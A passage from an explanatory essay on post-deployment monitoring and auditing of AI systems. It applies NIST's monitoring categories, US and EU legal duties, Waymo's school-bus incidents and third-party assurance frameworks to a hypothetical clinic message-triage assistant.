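NIST has no recommended schedule either. In AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues collect the problems people have with monitoring and leave solutions to later work. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted workshop comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The clinics could measure something in each category.

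| Category | What it covers | Possible measure at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of emergencies missed |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Seconds from arrival to label |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often nurses open routine messages out of order |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Pasted text that contains instructions to the model |
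| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Who has opened patients' messages, and why |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether patients with urgent symptoms now wait for a reply instead of calling an ambulance |

The participants' most basic complaint was that they had no trusted guidelines. They often didn't know what to monitor, which tools to trust or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. They also wanted ways to set a baseline and a threshold for action.

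Lack of information was another common problem. Developers, hosts and users each see only part of a system, and logs are often scattered across several services. Companies have few incentives to report incidents, and public incident databases each use their own criteria. In the clinics' case, the vendor might know that another hospital's assistant had missed the same kind of message but have no obligation to tell the clinics.

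Participants also mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and competitive pressure to release quickly. Monitoring can endanger privacy, since somebody has to read the messages. For functionality, Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of detecting drift and the lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. The lack of correct answers is less of a problem for the clinics, because a nurse can usually judge urgency from the message.

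Comments about human factors made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. That is plausible, and the January incident in Austin shows why the subject matters. But the counts depend on whom NIST invited and which papers it found, and the review included no papers after June 2025. The counts reflect what practitioners worry about, which may differ from what most often goes wrong.

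Several questions remained open. On timing, participants asked what the right cadence is, whether events or the calendar should determine it, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. A paper in the review also raises the question of when to stop re-evaluating a model. For the clinics, the arithmetic for missed emergencies partly answers the question of cadence. With only nine second-language emergencies a day, they could not confirm a small rise in missed ones any sooner by holding weekly review meetings.

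Participants asked who should monitor, who should repair what the monitoring finds, and how to spare users the work. Neither the vendor nor the clinics can do this alone, because the vendor knows when the model changes and the clinics know which patients ended up in hospital. Their contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes and the clinics to report misses, and it should set a deadline for repairs. One named person at the clinics also needs the authority to switch the assistant off without asking the vendor.

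### Legal duties and promised auditors

A private American clinic will find few of these answers in federal AI policy. US federal agencies have firmer duties under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Agencies must test AI that the memorandum classes as high-impact before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices unless they obtain a waiver. A federal veterans' hospital would have to consider these rules before it bought the clinics' assistant.

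The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, which would be the vendor. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and must report serious incidents. The Act's high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The rules for listed systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A vendor selling in Europe should check the amended text for the date that applies to its product.

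Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work without knowing exactly what to check against. They would also be examining the developers' controls, which provide no evidence about the clinics' queue.

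### When records pass for evidence

An organisation can meet all its duties and still not know how well its system works, as Lin and colleagues argue about driverless cars. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the reports don't include the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to look worse. California's reports on disengagements, when a car's automated system stops driving during a test, came from routes and conditions that each company chose. Both kinds of report help to spot problems, but neither can show which company's cars are safer.

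Their analysis also applies to Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, which may reflect a real improvement but doesn't establish one. A citation records what an official noticed and decided to punish, which may differ from what the cars did. The statement also omits how many stopped school buses the cars met, and they would meet fewer while schools are closed for the summer. Citations also cover only places where someone was looking. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms, and without them the incident might never have been reported.

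Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" to prevent this. Before using operational data to compare systems, evaluators would state which ability they are measuring, how many opportunities for failure there were, which conditions the claim covers, how events are recorded and who can see the data. Their position paper doesn't test the contract on a real system. They also acknowledge that independent evaluation is difficult because the operator usually has both the best data and the most interest in the result.

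The clinics could easily produce misleading records of their own. If reviewers read only the messages that the assistant had marked as emergencies, the clinics' files could show that staff completed all 12 monthly reviews on time, yet contain no information about emergencies that the assistant missed.

Compliance records are still useful evidence of when things happened. Because Waymo had to give the dates of its repair, NHTSA could see that incidents occurred after it. But it is a mistake to treat a record that the repair was installed on 17 November as evidence that the cars now stop.

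One remedy is to grade the paperwork and the performance separately, as *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) does in its framework for outside assessors. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to users, collects data, code and documents, and gives one grade for how the organisation did each part of the work and another for the result. The clinics might score well for having a monitoring plan and badly for missed emergencies. An assessor who can't get the necessary material gives the grade "inadequate access", which is better than giving a cautious pass.

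The evidence for the framework is limited so far. Its designers interviewed six experts and tried it on two systems. One was a document-tagging tool that a company had already retired, and the other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They don't claim to have shown that good processes produce good results.

An auditor could use NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator's letter to Waymo about the school buses, as a starting point for a list of what to request.

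| NHTSA asked Waymo for | An auditor could ask the clinics for |
|---|---|
| How many times each car had met a stopped school bus | How many emergencies arrived from each language group |
| The software version in each incident | The versions of the model, instructions and queue software for each missed emergency |
| How Waymo learned of each incident | Whether a sample, a nurse or a complaint revealed it |
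| All related tests, with their criteria and findings, including drafts | Every test run, including failed ones, and the date on which someone set each limit |
| Dated design changes, including those planned for the next 120 days | The same, from the vendor |
| Video of each incident and of any remote assistance | The original message and the queue log |

The first row matters most because a count of failures means little without the number of chances to fail. The dates in the fourth row show whether the clinics chose their limits before they saw the results.

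NHTSA can fine a company that doesn't answer. The clinics' auditor has only the access that the contracts provide, so the clinics should write that access into their agreement with the vendor before they buy.

The auditor should also collect some evidence independently. A random day's 2,000 messages would take the auditor's own nurses 11 hours to label and would contain about 60 emergencies. That is too few to confirm a reported miss rate of 2%, but enough to reveal a badly wrong one. If the true rate were 2%, the assistant would miss six or more of the 60 in fewer than one in 500 such audits, so the clinics would have trouble attributing six misses to chance.
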